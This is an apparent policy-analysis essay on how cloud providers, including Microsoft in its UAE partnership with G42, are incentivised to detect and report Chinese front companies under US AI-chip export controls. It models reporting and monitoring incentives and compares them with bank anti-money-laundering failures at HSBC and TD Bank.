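Microsoft's largest known conflict of this kind involves G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. American officials had criticised the company's ties to Chinese companies, including some linked to China's military, before Microsoft bought $1.5 billion of G42's shares in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board the same year, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025).

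The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, under which Microsoft agreed to police the conduct of G42, a company in which it also became a shareholder. Despite its name, the agreement is a binding contract between two private firms, which they drew up in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft says it commits both firms to meet or exceed US standards on security, export controls and know-your-customer checks. The deal also reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces.

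Licences from the Biden administration let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE, and in September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. The number of physical chips is much smaller because the later licences are for GB300s, which are far more powerful. In November 2025, Microsoft said its spending in the country would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029. More than $10 billion of this is for data centers and their equipment, much of which Microsoft could not take with it if it left.

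The commitment averages about $2.2 billion in spending a year over seven years, roughly what Microsoft Cloud took in every five days in 2024. Microsoft's statement does not include what the company earns in the UAE or what G42 pays it, so outsiders cannot tell how profitable the partnership is.

G42 also helps build Microsoft's data centers through Khazna, a developer in which it holds 60 percent. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that Microsoft and G42 executives told four visiting American policy researchers in late 2024 that Khazna was building three data centers for Microsoft, with room for nearly 100,000 H100s. The UAE embassy helped arrange the visit. Microsoft has therefore invested in G42, works with it as a local partner, and relies on a developer that G42 majority-owns.

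The visitors also heard that G42 had removed Chinese equipment that had cost up to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said that their staff had watched some of it being discarded. This is useful evidence, but Microsoft needed licences that depended on G42's good behaviour, so its officials were not impartial. The CSIS researchers were wary because G42 had reportedly transferred its Chinese investments to a new fund, Lunate, which the same national security adviser oversees.

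On July 10, 2026, the United States loosened its controls on the UAE when BIS began to allow the country's government and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 among the approved companies, along with American firms such as Amazon. Under the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the two Emirati companies must apply to keep their status unless they become US companies by April 6, 2027. BIS considers an applicant's compliance record when it decides. The approval does not override controls on end use, so G42 would still need a licence to supply Chinese companies with computing power above the November threshold.

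Microsoft's hold over G42 has weakened because G42 can now import its own advanced chips. While BIS was licensing such chips to few companies in the UAE, G42 had good reason to accept Microsoft's conditions. G42 told the CSIS visitors that it wanted 10 to 100 times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement. Microsoft had itself supported wider access, and described its 2025 licence as a "first step", according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*.

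### Reporting a host government's company

Suppose in early 2027 Microsoft employees in Abu Dhabi find signs that a Chinese firm is using G42's chips through a front company. If the same signs were in an ordinary tenant's account, Microsoft could suspend the account, tell BIS and rent the servers to somebody else. The tenant could do little to retaliate.

If Microsoft reported G42 to BIS, the report would arrive shortly before the April deadline, and G42 could lose its access to chips. That would reduce the value of Microsoft's shares in G42. Microsoft would also be accusing a company led by one of the most powerful officials in the UAE, whose government controls the permits, electricity and visas that Microsoft needs. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and contractors in the country, and its local managers would see the risk even if the government made no threats.

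Smith's board seat might help Microsoft discover a problem, since directors see plans and accounts that a supplier does not. But directors normally owe loyalty to the company they serve and must keep its secrets, so Microsoft might find it harder to pass on what Smith learned as a director than what its engineers saw in a data center.

Microsoft might also reasonably doubt that the US government would welcome an awkward report about an Emirati partner, and wonder whether it would lead to an investigation or only an angry response. In its July rule, BIS praises the UAE as a military and commercial partner and promises to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also heads. MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE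 firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. Microsoft is also MGX's partner in a fund for AI data centers.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft has held back a report about G42, and it has some reasons to be candid. If BIS learned of a diversion from someone else and found that Microsoft had known, Microsoft would be in far more trouble than if it had reported the diversion itself. According to G42's documents, the conditions of the chip licences also included telling BIS about non-compliance, and it is easier to report a partner when a licence requires it. Under the July rule, chips can arrive without a licence and therefore without those conditions, which makes reporting more of a choice unless BIS attaches a similar duty to its approvals.

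### Sales teams, resellers and local affiliates

A cloud company may want to avoid doubtful customers while some of its employees want to sign them. Suppose a salesperson earns 1 percent of a $20 million contract and receives the $200,000 within the year. If the customer turns out to be a front, a penalty may follow several years later, when the salesperson may have left, and it will fall mainly on the company.

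Cloud providers do not publish their commission plans, but the Reuters investigation shows that a company's sales message can differ from its stated policy. Two former executives told Reuters that Amazon had dedicated teams selling to Chinese clients at home and abroad. In May 2024 the head of AWS in Greater China promoted Amazon's AI platform at a conference in Shanghai, citing access to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, as one of its attractions. Anthropic's terms prohibited access to Claude from China, as an AWS spokesperson pointed out when Reuters asked. Without explaining why, AWS then noted on dozens of its Chinese-language posts that some services were not available in its China regions, and deleted several other posts.

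Resellers have even less reason to be careful. Yunda could earn a margin on Shenzhen University's account, and a small Chinese intermediary probably has no assets in the United States that a court could seize. The reseller knows who the final user is, but the provider may see only the reseller's name, which helps the provider if liability depends on knowledge. In this case AWS could have learned more fairly easily, since the tenders that named it were on public databases.

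Local affiliates fall between the two. A parent company probably judges the manager of its Malaysian subsidiary on how full the data center is, although the parent could lose its chips worldwide over a serious violation there. A parent that wants honest screening has to take the decision away from people whose bonuses depend on it. This is harder for an independent operator such as Aolani, because the owner may be the one who decides whether to keep the main customer.

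### Why a provider might want strict enforcement

Most of the contracts above are small compared with what a provider would lose if BIS stopped its supply of chips. A large cloud company needs new chips every year to serve all its customers, Chinese or not. Microsoft attributes its early UAE licences largely to its work to meet the security conditions, so careful compliance has already brought it business that others could not get.

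The US government is also a customer, and a provider that officials no longer trusted could lose government work. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud orders worth up to $9 billion over several years. But the four companies share that $9 billion, while Oracle would have had the whole $7 billion from Tencent, so the risk of losing military contracts is not necessarily enough to make a provider enforce the controls. A foreign neocloud with no such contracts does not face that risk.

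AWS's hurried editing of its posts suggests that reputation matters too. Lenders may have a stronger effect on small operators, which might ignore a distant American regulator but will find it harder to ignore the bank financing their buildings. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that banks and funds slowed or paused financing for data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent within days of the November rule. Four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although nobody had reported a cancelled deal. Banks also began to ask for export-control clauses before lending.

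Strict enforcement can make careful providers richer by removing their competitors. A G42 executive complained to the CSIS visitors that compliance costs were driving customers to companies with looser controls, and wanted the United States to apply standard requirements worldwide. If BIS did so, G42 would still have those costs, but they would no longer put it at a disadvantage. The largest American providers could gain more. They already have the lawyers and security certificates that a small cloud company would have to pay for, and the November rule exempts them from the five-country licence requirement.

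The same argument came up over the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let approved American companies build data centers across most of the world with a single authorisation. Patel said on ChinaTalk that companies that obtained one would "benefit massively". The host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that a country like Brunei might have to buy from AWS because it could not build its own AI cloud. Yet Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not support the rule. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, was not surprised, because companies rarely welcome new oversight of most of their business. The three companies may also have expected to lose some customers, including ByteDance.

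A provider gains most if BIS is strict with its competitors and lenient with the provider itself. This gives it a good reason to report a rival that serves a hidden Chinese customer, but no reason to look for such customers among its own tenants. The other incentives have a similar weakness, because officials, journalists and banks can punish a provider only for customers they find out about. Oracle gave up $7 billion before any rule required it to, but it was under pressure because Tencent is one of the best-known companies in China and American officials had objected to the deal. A front company with an Indonesian address would not have created that pressure.

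## Why a firm policing its own customers reports too little or too much

A cloud provider that discovers a front company among its tenants cannot legally keep serving it without a licence, but in most cases no rule requires the provider to tell BIS. Whether it does depends largely on how much reporting would harm it and how much silence might. A provider can also avoid the choice by checking so little that it never finds the front company. But if officials punish silence harshly enough, providers may report almost all their customers.

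### When reporting costs less than silence

A provider that reports a violation loses the future profit from that customer, V, and pays a fine, f, which BIS reduces because the provider came forward. A provider that stays silent keeps the customer unless officials find out. Call the chance of that p, and the fine the provider would then pay F. If the provider cares only about money, it reports when

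p × F ≥ V + f.

The figures below are illustrative. The anchor tenant is a customer that rents most of a data center.

| | Small tenant | Anchor tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit from the customer (V) | $200,000 | $150 million |
| Fine after disclosure (f) | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Fine if caught (F) | $5 million | $300 million |
| Chance of being caught (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost of silence (p × F) | $500,000 | $30 million |
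| Cost of reporting (V + f) | $300,000 | $155 million |
| Cheaper course | Report | Stay silent |

The provider doesn't report the anchor tenant because the profit at stake is 750 times as large as for the small tenant, while the fine for not reporting is only 60 times as large. A 6 percent chance of getting caught is enough to make the provider report the small tenant, but the chance would have to reach 52 percent for it to report the anchor tenant.

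BIS can make reporting cheaper by reducing the fine, f, but this barely changes a provider's incentive to report large customers. If BIS waived the fine, the required chance would fall from 6 to 4 percent for the small tenant but only from 52 to 50 percent for the anchor tenant, because the provider would still lose $150 million in profit.

The inequality is a simplification. A provider caught staying silent usually loses the customer on top of paying the fine, which raises the expected cost of hiding the anchor tenant from $30 million to $45 million, still far below $155 million. But rent arrives every month while an investigation may take years, so a provider short of cash will give the fine less weight.

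The provider could also end the contract on some pretext and tell nobody. With the small tenant, it would lose the $200,000 in profit but avoid the reduced fine. Officials are less likely to trace a tenant that has already left. If that cuts the chance of getting caught to 1 percent, the expected fine is $50,000 and the quiet exit costs $250,000 in total, less than the $300,000 for reporting. BIS learns nothing, and the front company can apply to another provider. Leniency is more useful here, because if disclosure brought no fine, reporting would be cheaper than the quiet exit.

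### Why a provider may prefer not to look

The provider first decides how closely to check its tenants. Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that holding a company liable for every violation can discourage it from monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman restate the argument with a worked example in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Both papers concern companies and their employees, but much of the reasoning also applies to providers and their tenants.

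Monitoring deters some people from breaking the rules, which lowers a company's expected fines. But it also makes officials more likely to detect the violations that still happen, which raises those fines. Arlen and Kraakman call these the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect.

In one example, five employees of a company that doesn't monitor its staff break the law, and officials have a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation, so the company expects to pay one fine. If the company monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. With a fine of $10 million and monitoring costs of $5 million, the company expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't monitor and $20 million if it does. If the government raises the fine to $100 million, those totals become $100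 million and $155 million. Raising the fine widens the gap, so no fine is large enough to make monitoring the less expensive choice.

A heavier fine encourages a company to monitor only if monitoring lowers its expected fines, which equal the number of violations, times the chance of detecting each one, times the fine. Monitoring lowers them only if it cuts violations by a larger factor than it raises the chance of detection. In another of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, monitoring reduces violations from five to two and raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in three. The company then expects to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of one, so a heavier fine encourages it to monitor.

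Monitoring raises the chance of detection partly because investigators can demand a company's own records, and the company has no constitutional right to withhold records that incriminate it. Arlen and Kraakman cite Princeton Newport, a securities firm whose trading records led the government to suspect an employee of illegal trading. Officials later found evidence against the firm in its documents and recordings of traders' phone calls. A cloud provider that investigates a tenant also creates records, such as a compliance officer's note that the tenant's parent company may be in Shenzhen.

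Arlen's argument probably applies more strongly to cloud providers than to the companies she had in mind. In her model, a company is liable for a violation whether or not it knew, so monitoring only makes the violation easier for officials to discover. Under the November 2026 rule, a provider needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of what the computing power is for. A provider that checks a tenant and finds a Chinese parent therefore acquires a legal duty it might not have had without checking.

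A cloud provider also earns money from the customers it polices. Arlen and Kraakman note that if violations benefit a company, monitoring costs it the profit from each violation it deters. This matters little when an employee's fraud brings the company nothing, but for a cloud provider the violation is a contract with a paying customer.

Deterrence may be weak too. A front company cannot see whether the provider traces its owners or files its papers unread, and it has little reason to stay away if it expects no one to read them. Arlen and Kraakman describe the same problem in brokerage firms, whose dealers often cannot tell whether the firm is recording their calls or whether anyone will listen to the recordings. A provider can make some checks visible by demanding ownership documents before it opens an account. This may turn away careless applicants, but it also shows careful ones which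 documents to forge.

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make liability depend on whether the company monitored properly. In the first example, a company that did the required monitoring would spend $5 million on it and pay no fine. A company that did none would still expect to pay $10 million, so it monitors. But courts and officials have to know what proper monitoring is. If they ask for too little, companies will do too little, and uncertainty about the standard can distort companies' behaviour even if courts get it right on average. Arlen and Kraakman still think that a poorly specified duty will produce some monitoring, while liability for every violation may produce none.

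BIS's call for "robust due diligence" goes partway towards such a duty, but providers cannot be sure what they would gain from doing more until BIS specifies which checks would protect them.

### Deliberate ignorance and its limits

The EAR's rule against self-blinding counters the crudest form of deliberate ignorance. If a manager orders staff not to ask about a tenant's parent company, the provider loses the legal benefit of not knowing, and the order looks worse in court than an honest mistake would.

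Knowledge is harder to prove when nobody gave such an order. A provider might have designed its sign-up form years ago without a question about ownership, or set its software to approve any company with a valid registration and a working bank account. Officials could call this negligent, but they would have to show that somebody was aware of a high probability that a particular customer was Chinese, and the design of a form is weak evidence of that.

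Information can also be scattered across a company. An engineer might notice that a Singaporean tenant's staff all work Shanghai hours, while the billing department receives payments from a Hong Kong bank and the compliance team has a certificate naming a Singaporean director. Each fact has an innocent explanation, and prosecutors may struggle to prove that the provider knew something none of its employees had pieced together. A provider could connect such facts by requiring staff to report them to a single office, but that office's files would then be the best evidence against the provider.

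The reporting model can include the value of ignorance if p is split into the chance that officials discover the tenant and the chance that they can then prove the provider knew. If officials have a 12.5 percent chance of discovering the anchor tenant and an 80 percent chance of proving knowledge from the provider's files, p is 10 percent, as before. If the provider never opened a file on the tenant, the chance of proof might be only 20 percent, which would reduce p to 2.5 percent and the expected fine from $30 million to $7.5 million. Ignorance would then save the provider $22.5 million in expected fines, on top of what it saves on investigators.

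The due diligence that BIS now expects should make it easier to prove a case against a provider that asks its customers nothing. It may help less against a provider that asks a few easy questions, because that provider can show officials a completed form, a company certificate and a signed promise, and say that nothing in them was suspicious. BIS would then have to prove that the checks weren't thorough enough, which is harder than proving that there were none.

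### Resellers and layers of ownership

A provider doesn't have to tell its staff to ignore the facts if its business is structured so that the facts don't reach them. The licence requirement depends on the customer's ultimate parent, but the provider usually begins with a document about the customer alone. A Singaporean customer may belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a Cayman Islands fund, which a company in Shenzhen controls. Every certificate the customer supplies could be genuine without revealing the Shenzhen company.

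Tracing each layer takes time and money, and the first layers are usually the cheapest to check. A provider that stops at the holding company has made a real inquiry, found no link to China, and may even believe the customer is innocent. A front company can exploit this by adding another layer for a few thousand dollars, while the provider may need a lawyer in another country to look behind it.

A provider that sells through a reseller may never learn the final customer's name. But resellers also have legitimate uses, such as billing in local currency and providing support in the local language, so selling through one is not evidence of a provider's motives.

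The reseller's margin can be what a provider pays to know less about its customer. Suppose the anchor tenant rents through a reseller that keeps $15 million of the $150 million profit. If the arrangement reduces the provider's expected fine by $22.5 million, as in the example above, the provider comes out $7.5 million ahead. BIS has little leverage over the reseller, which may not need American chips of its own.

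Rules that pass the duty to check down a chain of companies, as the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China does, can leave every company with a document but without the facts. The chip seller holds a promise from the provider, which holds one from the reseller, which holds one from the customer. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer identification would have partly closed this gap by also covering American providers' foreign resellers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

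### How heavy penalties can produce useless reports

Requiring reports, as bank regulators do, and severely punishing firms that fail to file them can backfire, as Előd Takáts (2011) showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. Firms may raise so many false alarms that real ones are ignored, as in the fable the title refers to. The economists dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) call excessive reporting a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to fix.

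In the 2006 working-paper version of Takáts's model, a bank can pay to check a transaction for money laundering. The check gives a high or low signal, which is right more often than not but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether a report exists, because the bank cannot fit everything it knows about a customer into a short form. The government investigates some transactions and fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank did not report. The bank pays nothing for a false alarm beyond the cost of filing.

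The same structure can be applied to a provider with 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are fronts. A check costs $2,000 per account and gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. It flags 80 of the fronts, but also 180 of the 900 innocent customers. Filing a report costs another $2,000. If BIS has a 5 percent chance of discovering any front that the provider didn't report, the provider's cheapest course depends on the fine for each one:

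| Fine per unreported front | Provider's cheapest course | Reports | Reports that concern a front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $630,000 | Check nobody | 0 | None |
| $630,000 to $1.48 million | Check everyone and report the flagged accounts | 260 | 31% |
| Above $1.48 million | Check everyone and report every account | 1,000 | 10% |

The upper limit comes from the 740 accounts that passed the check. Twenty of them are fronts, and with a 5 percent chance of discovery for each, the provider expects to pay one fine. Reporting all 740 would remove that risk for $1.48 million, so it is worth doing once the fine exceeds that amount. BIS then receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 percent concern fronts, the same share it would find by picking accounts at random.

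In Takáts's model, fines that are too high lead to no more prosecutions than fines so low that banks report nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the banks have paid for checks and reports that help nobody. More investigation can also cause excessive reporting, even if the fine stays the same. If BIS doubled its chance of discovering an unreported front to 10 percent, the provider above would start to report everyone at a fine of $740,000. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as the harm from money laundering rises, because the government will then investigate more, which puts more pressure on banks.

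Takáts suggests lower fines, a period of immunity for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. A fee charges the sender for some of the harm done by diluting everyone else's reports. If BIS charged the provider $5,000 per report, reporting the 740 unflagged accounts would cost $5.18 million, so a $2 million fine would no longer lead it to report everyone. He also suggests returning the money to the industry, since the fee is meant to discourage weak reports.

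Heavier supervision can increase reporting without adding only poor reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks had this effect.

The model fits a hyperscaler with millions of accounts better than a neocloud with twenty customers, because the neocloud could send BIS a full file on each one. Reporting also affects customer relationships differently for cloud providers than for banks. A provider can report a vague suspicion and continue the service, because such a suspicion is not awareness of a high probability. If it reports strong evidence that a tenant is Chinese, it has documented its knowledge and must stop the service or obtain a licence. Providers therefore have more reason to avoid strong reports than weak ones, the opposite of what BIS would want.

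A provider under a bank-style duty could report too much and too little at once. It might send BIS hundreds of reports about small customers with unusual addresses but none about the anchor tenant that fills its largest building. In the example above, an account that fails the check has a 31 percent chance of being a front. If the anchor tenant failed, the provider's expected fine for not reporting it would be 31 percent of 5 percent of $300 million, or about $4.6 million, compared with $150 million in profit.

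Without such a duty, providers have little reason to send BIS too many reports. The same fear of blame may instead lead them to refuse customers they are unsure about or to apply for licences they do not need, which would take up the time of the officials who review applications.

### When repeated dealing keeps a provider honest

Cloud providers might reply that they deal with BIS repeatedly. A provider risks its future supply of chips if it hides a violation, and it can expect officials to trust it next time if it reports honestly.

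Arlen and Kraakman discuss when reputation can hold a company to a promise, in their case a promise to its employees that it will police them. Reputation works best when others quickly notice a breach and losing credibility would do the company serious harm later. The relationship must also have no fixed end. If both sides know which year will be the last, the company has no reputation to protect in that year. It then has no reason to keep its promise in the year before, and so on back to the start. A high chance that the company will fail has a similar effect.

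To include this in the reporting model, let L be the value of the future business that a provider would lose if BIS cut off its chips, and s the chance that BIS would actually do so after catching it. The provider reports when

p × (F + s × L) ≥ V + f.

Suppose the hyperscaler with the anchor tenant from the first example also has $5 billion of future business that depends on American chips. If BIS would certainly cut it off, the expected cost of staying silent is 10 percent of $5.3 billion, or $530 million. Reporting costs $155 million, so the hyperscaler reports even its anchor tenant, and the providers' reply is correct in this case.

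But a hyperscaler may doubt that BIS would carry out the threat. Cutting off one of the largest American cloud companies would hurt its other customers, including parts of the US government. If the hyperscaler puts the chance at 5 percent, the expected cost of silence falls to $55 million and it keeps quiet. The threat works only if the hyperscaler puts the chance at 25 percent or more. BIS could make the threat more believable by limiting it, for example by suspending exports to the company's data centers in one country, but the company would then have less to lose.

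BIS could cut off a small foreign neocloud with much less disruption, but the neocloud may have little business to lose apart from the anchor tenant. If its other business is worth $200 million and the chance of a cut-off is 90 percent, the expected cost of silence is $48 million, less than a third of the cost of reporting. A neocloud that plans to sell its chips and close when the tenant's lease expires has even less reason to protect its reputation.

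Reputation is a weaker incentive for companies of any size when detection is slow, and a front company may operate for years before anyone notices. The incentive also depends on providers believing that the officials they deal with will still be the ones deciding their case. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the November rule, so goodwill with BIS's licensing staff may count for less than providers hope.

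A record of honest reports is also hard to interpret. Arlen and Kraakman point out that employees who see their company report some violations cannot tell whether it reports every violation it finds. Nor can BIS tell when a provider discloses ten small tenants a year. The provider may be reporting everything it discovers, or it may be giving up $2 million in profit to earn the trust that protects a $150 million contract.

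## What banks did when given the same job

Since the 1990s, American banks have had to report customers they suspect of crime. They and other financial firms now send the government almost five million of these reports a year, and investigators do use them. But HSBC and TD Bank both neglected the work for years to save money, even though regulators had already ordered each to improve.

### What the law requires of a bank

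The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to run an anti-money-laundering program, not just report what it happens to notice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), a charging document, lists five parts of such a program: internal controls, a named officer in charge, staff training, independent audits, and continuing checks on customers in proportion to their risk.

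A bank that wilfully fails to maintain such a program commits a crime, and prosecutors need not prove that it knew what any particular customer was doing. BIS would struggle to bring a similar charge against a cloud provider, because the provider's liability depends on what it knew about particular customers.

When a customer opens an account, the bank must record the customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must generally identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of it, along with one person who controls it. Five owners with 20 percent each would all fall below the ownership threshold.

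The bank then monitors the account. Large banks use software that produces an alert when transactions match a set scenario, such as repeated cash deposits followed immediately by transfers abroad. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether to investigate further or file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, which requires no judgement about the customer.

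Federal law protects a bank and its staff from lawsuits over the reports they file. It also forbids them to tell the customer about a report, since a warned customer could move the money. The bank can usually keep the account open afterwards, so it loses much less from a well-founded report than a cloud provider would.

Banks are also allowed to share their suspicions with one another, which helps against criminals who spread their business among several banks. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), more than 7,200 institutions had registered to do this, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such sharing.

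Government examiners inspect banks to see whether all this works. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can fine a bank, restrict its growth or order it to fix its program.

### Volumes, costs and recent changes

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. It also received 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2025. Banks and credit unions file about half of the suspicious activity reports, and casinos, money transmitters and other firms file the rest. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million for the calendar year. The periods mostly overlap, so the difference probably comes from how filings are counted.

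Investigators use the reports more often to advance a case than to start one. In fiscal 2025, 89 percent of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main subject, but only 12 percent began with a filing. FinCEN counts about 20,000 suspicious activity reports on people under investigation in five FBI programs, equal to about 0.4 percent of a year's filings. The useful share must be larger, because other agencies also search the reports and an old report can become useful years later.

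Compliance costs small banks the most relative to their operating expenses. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that compliance cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest.

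Officials have been loosening the system. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks they need not document a decision not to file a report. Before then, a cautious bank might have found filing a report nearly as easy as writing down why it had not. FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programs on April 7, 2026, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that if a bank has properly established its program, regulators would generally act against it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it.

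The proposal may change less than it seems to. Subject to Inquiry (2026), a legal blog, notes that FinCEN's director described much the same policy in 2014. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for the banks it supervises. In August FinCEN permanently ended the requirement that American companies report their owners to the government, which leaves banks more dependent on what customers tell them.

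In November FinCEN proposed to change the checks banks make on companies' owners. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), banks would no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account, an exemption FinCEN had already granted by order. The proposal would also specify what a bank must learn about each owner and confirm that it may ask for more, whereas BIS has given cloud providers no such list.

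### HSBC

HSBC, a banking group based in London, owned one bank in the United States and another in Mexico. The American bank moved money for the Mexican one and bought its surplus dollar bills, so it had to police a sister company that was also one of its largest Mexican customers.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC agreed to as part of its settlement, describes how HSBC's American bank understaffed its anti-money-laundering program. From 2003 to 2006 the bank was under a written agreement with its regulators to improve its customer checks and its monitoring of transfers. A year after the agreement ended, it had fewer anti-money-laundering staff than its own plans required, and executives froze staffing to raise the bank's return on equity. By March 2008 four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month, or at least 150 each per working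 day, which allows about three minutes per alert. By the time of the settlement, about 430 people were doing this work.

HSBC sorted countries into four risk categories and generally did not check transfers by customers in the lowest two. It put Mexico in the lowest category, although the State Department had named the country a primary money-laundering concern in 2000. As a result, more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC Mexico went unmonitored between 2006 and May 2009. A higher rating for Mexico would have sent many more alerts to the same four people.

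The American bank also had a written policy of doing no due diligence on other HSBC companies, though the law made no exception for them. In July 2006, a few months after FinCEN warned that smugglers were taking drug money into Mexico as cash, the bank stopped its monthly checks on the banknotes it bought from those companies. By the end of 2008 it had bought another $9.4 billion in banknotes from HSBC Mexico.

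Compliance staff at HSBC Mexico identified suspicious customers, but senior business executives repeatedly overruled their committee's recommendations to close accounts. In December 2008 about 675 accounts were awaiting closure on suspicion of money laundering, some since 2005, and all stayed open into 2009. Mexican officials told the bank's chief executive in February 2008 that they had a recording of a drug lord calling HSBC Mexico the place to launder money. The bank went on to export more dollars that year than in any previous year, over $4.1 billion. Prosecutors say traffickers were depositing cash in boxes made to fit the teller windows.

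HSBC's head office knew about the problems in Mexico but did not adequately warn its American bank. When the American bank's top compliance officer asked why, the group's head of compliance replied that HSBC did not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another". The same problem could arise under the exemption for American companies in the November 2026 chip rule. A parent company may well know what is happening in its Malaysian subsidiary, but it might not tell the people who answer to US regulators.

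Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through HSBC's American bank. In December 2012, HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. These sums also covered violations of sanctions on Iran and other countries.

Prosecutors filed criminal charges against HSBC but deferred them for five years while an independent monitor oversaw the bank. HSBC replaced almost all its senior management and took back bonuses from its most senior anti-money-laundering and compliance officers. The Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case* reported that prosecutors charged no executives. When the five years ended, the Justice Department moved to dismiss the charges, according to the South China Morning Post.

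### TD Bank

Canadian-owned TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, paid $37.5 million in penalties in 2013 for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme. Over the next decade it did little to improve its monitoring.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD Bank's software did not monitor 92 percent of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74 percent of the total value. They included all domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearinghouse system, most checks and all transfers between TD accounts. Many were low-risk, so these figures do not measure what share of the laundering TD missed. But TD never systematically reviewed its decision, made around 2008, to leave them out.

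Some of the monitoring that TD did carry out had little chance of working. In 2020 it added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. TD limited customers to $10,000 on Zelle over 30 days, so the scenarios would almost never have flagged anyone's Zelle transfers.

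TD's executives expected every department to keep the same budget from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose about 26 percent. In 2012, 2019 and 2020, employees proposed monitoring electronic transfers, and managers turned them down each time. From 2014 to 2022 the bank added no monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine, which reduced the number of alerts it had to pay people to review.

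Even so, a consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that TD's analysts could not concentrate on high-risk customers. Fear of fines can also make important cases hard to find among trivial ones, but at TD the main cause was cost-cutting.

Examiners did notice the weakness in TD's monitoring, but for years they accepted the bank's assurances that it was working on a fix. In 2015 the OCC told TD to monitor high-risk customers more closely. The bank began designing new monitoring scenarios and told the examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that they were in development. But TD's senior anti-money-laundering executive had put the project on hold in 2017, partly because of its cost, and the bank never finished it.

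One man moved more than $470 million through TD, often by depositing cash in other people's accounts. He had tried many banks and put most of the money through TD because its rules were the loosest. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing his transactions. The bank filed the required cash reports, but in more than 500 of them it did not identify him as the person making the transaction. BIS could have the same problem if a cloud provider reports a customer's registered name but not who is using the chips.

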